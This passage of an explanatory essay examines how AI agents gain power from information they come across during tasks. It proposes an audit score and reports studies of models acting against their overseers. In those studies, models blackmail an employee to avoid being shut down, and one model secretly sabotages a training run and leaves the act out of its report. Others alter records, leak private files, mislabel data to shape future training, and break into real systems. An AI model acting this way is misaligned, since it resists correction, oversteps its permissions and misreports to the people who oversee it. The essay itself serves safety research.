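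The theory therefore supports a claim about what an agent could do with incidental knowledge more strongly than one about what it will do.

### Holding useful knowledge and seeking it

The office agent found the payroll password without looking for it. Turner and colleagues would still say that opening the setup note sought more power than leaving it closed, because in their theory an action seeks power if it leads, on average, to states in which the agent has more power. That definition doesn't depend on why the agent acted. In ordinary language, the agent has the means to do more but didn't seek them.

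If an agent happens to learn a password during a task, an administrator can change the password and delete the agent's notes. If the agent went looking for the password, it will probably look again, so the developer has to change the model or restrict what the agent can access.

A transcript often doesn't show whether an agent opened a file to look for access or was just browsing, because the call is the same either way. A developer could test for the difference by giving the agent a budget task many times with a file called "payroll login" in the folder, and telling it in half the runs that the payroll server is switched off. An agent looking for access would have little reason to open the file in those runs, while one that was just browsing would open it about equally often in both halves. Fewer openings wouldn't prove that the agent was looking for access, since a browsing agent might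 also skip the file because the message made payroll seem irrelevant.

### A thousand salaries and one key

The amount an agent learns is a poor guide to how much power it gains. Suppose it reads a list of 1,000 salaries and, separately, a short access key. The salaries contain far more bits of information, and the exposure rates used to measure over-collection would count each discovery as one case. But suppose the salaries help with 1% of goals, raising the chance of success by 0.5, while the key helps with 30% of goals and raises it by 2/3. The salaries then add 0.005 to the agent's power and the key adds 0.2, which is 40 times as much.

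A fact about a person can give an agent more power than a fact about a system. The time of the nightly backup may be useful for hardly any goals, while an embarrassing fact about the person who controls the agent's permissions could be useful for many.

An audit aimed at power would therefore weigh three things. Breadth, $b$, is the share of goals that the knowledge helps with. The gain, $d$, is how much it raises the chance of success on those goals, given the actions available to the agent. Persistence, $m$, is the number of future tasks during which the agent still has the knowledge and the knowledge still works. Multiplying them gives

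$$\text{score} = b \times d \times m$$

If the future tasks are a fair sample of the goals, the score is the number of extra successes the knowledge makes possible. The invented figures below show how the items in the dean's office might compare.

| What the agent holds | Breadth | Gain | Persistence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 salaries, saved in its notes | 1% | 0.5 | 50 tasks | 0.25 |
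| Payroll password, with no route to the server | 30% | 0 | 50 tasks | 0 |
| Payroll password, with the server in reach | 30% | 2/3 | 50 tasks | 10 |
| Login code that expires after one task | 30% | 2/3 | 1 task | 0.2 |

An administrator could lower the score by reducing any of its factors. Changing the password after every task would cut the score from 10 to 0.2. Blocking the route to the server would cut it to zero until somebody reopened the route. Giving the payroll account fewer permissions would reduce the breadth.

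To estimate breadth and gain together, a developer could give the same 100 varied goals to two copies of the agent, one with the knowledge and one without, in an isolated copy of the office. If the knowledge turned 20 failures into successes and caused no new failures, the estimated gain in power would be 0.2. With only 100 goals, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.13 to 0.29. The developer should test everything the agent has kept at once, because a password and a network address may give it much more power together than separately.

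This approach would help with secrets that nobody thought to list. The test could show that the setup note matters even if nobody had labelled it sensitive, as long as at least one of the goals gives the agent a use for it. Testers have to choose the goals well, and a more capable model may find uses that the tested one missed.

A power audit couldn't replace a privacy audit, though. Baker's medical history might score close to zero for power because it helps with almost nothing the agent could want to do, but Baker would still have good reason to object if the agent read it.

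### Blackmail with facts from an inbox

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would act on compromising information they came across while doing assigned work. The models could read a fictional company's internal emails and, as heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* explains, send messages without human approval. In those emails, a model read that an employee who was having an affair planned to shut it down and replace it. The model could accept the replacement, but most models usually threatened to reveal the affair instead.

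Fortune (2025) and heise online report the following rates.

| Model | Runs with blackmail (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 |

The affair was unrelated to the models' work. Knowing about it gave the models power because they could send the employee a threat and the employee could stop the shutdown. A model that could only read emails would have learned the same information but couldn't have acted on it.

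Critics can fairly object that the scenario was contrived. The researchers wrote both facts into the emails and built the situation around a conflict that the model could settle by blackmail. Few office inboxes contain both a plan to replace the assistant and evidence against the person in charge of it. In a more extreme scenario from the same study, models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use, but they are evidence against the assumption that a model will connect unrelated facts only when asked.

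According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test. Training on similar scenarios, with examples in which the model resisted temptation, reduced misbehaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise users on their ethical dilemmas worked equally well, even though it used far less data and the data resembled the test much less.

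That makes the improvement more likely to carry over to other situations. But Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios like those in the test, yet it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A perfect score on blackmail may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model will do with a different kind of incidental knowledge.

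### Experiments with newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent works for a fictional AI research team that plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent learns from the team's messages that it has objected before, that the decision is final and that the training run will start that night.

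In the run described most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would only restart it. It then examined the training code and found that the job would load a saved file without checking it against the approved version. It put a file of zeros where the job would load it, so the job finished normally but changed nothing. The model left this out of its report and admitted it only when the project leader asked direct questions.

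The agent received the messages as background to its job, but what it learned from them led it to search the code for the weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an action in one run, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 runs. Those ten still often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did so in 13 of 20 runs.

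In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent on his laptop to tell investors how much money they will get back. The company's files show a $35,000 payment to the founder that the investors don't know about. GPT-5.5 used this knowledge both for and against the founder. In 13 of 20 runs, it created or altered company records in a way that could hide evidence against him. In one run, it sent information from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, then warned investors after he had told it to stop. The agent exposed private information on its own judgement and could have been wrong about him, even though the warning may seem admirable.

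A third experiment isolates the effect of telling a model one fact it doesn't need for its task. The researchers gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In some runs, the prompt also said that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

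| What Claude Mythos Preview read about the labels | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" would discourage such refusals | 85.6 |
| Nothing about the consequences | 27.8 |
| "Compliant" would discourage the labelled behaviour | 16.7 |

All three conditions used the same transcripts and had 90 answers each, so the stated consequence must account for most of the difference. In some of its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the AI had refused, then chose the wrong label to protect that behaviour in future models. Knowing how its answer would be used gave the model a way to influence something well beyond the task.

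When they read that the label "non-compliant" would discourage refusals, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers picked refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label about three quarters of the time, mostly because it declined to.

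Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, and tailored some to particular models. They warn against using the rates to rank models. Some models may also have suspected they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, and it acted secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. Those numbers are too small to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour.

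In more ordinary conditions, models seem to use what they find much less. In Lim and Neo's simulated programming sessions, agents used a colleague's login details in only a few percent of cases. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

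In one of the incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model obtained credentials and got into further systems. In another, the model identified an account it had entered as unconnected with the exercise and stopped its attack. These models had instructions to attack something, so the credentials were hardly incidental, and the models seem to have been trying only to finish the assigned test. An agent doesn't need an unusual motive to use a credential it has found, because credentials are useful for assigned goals too.
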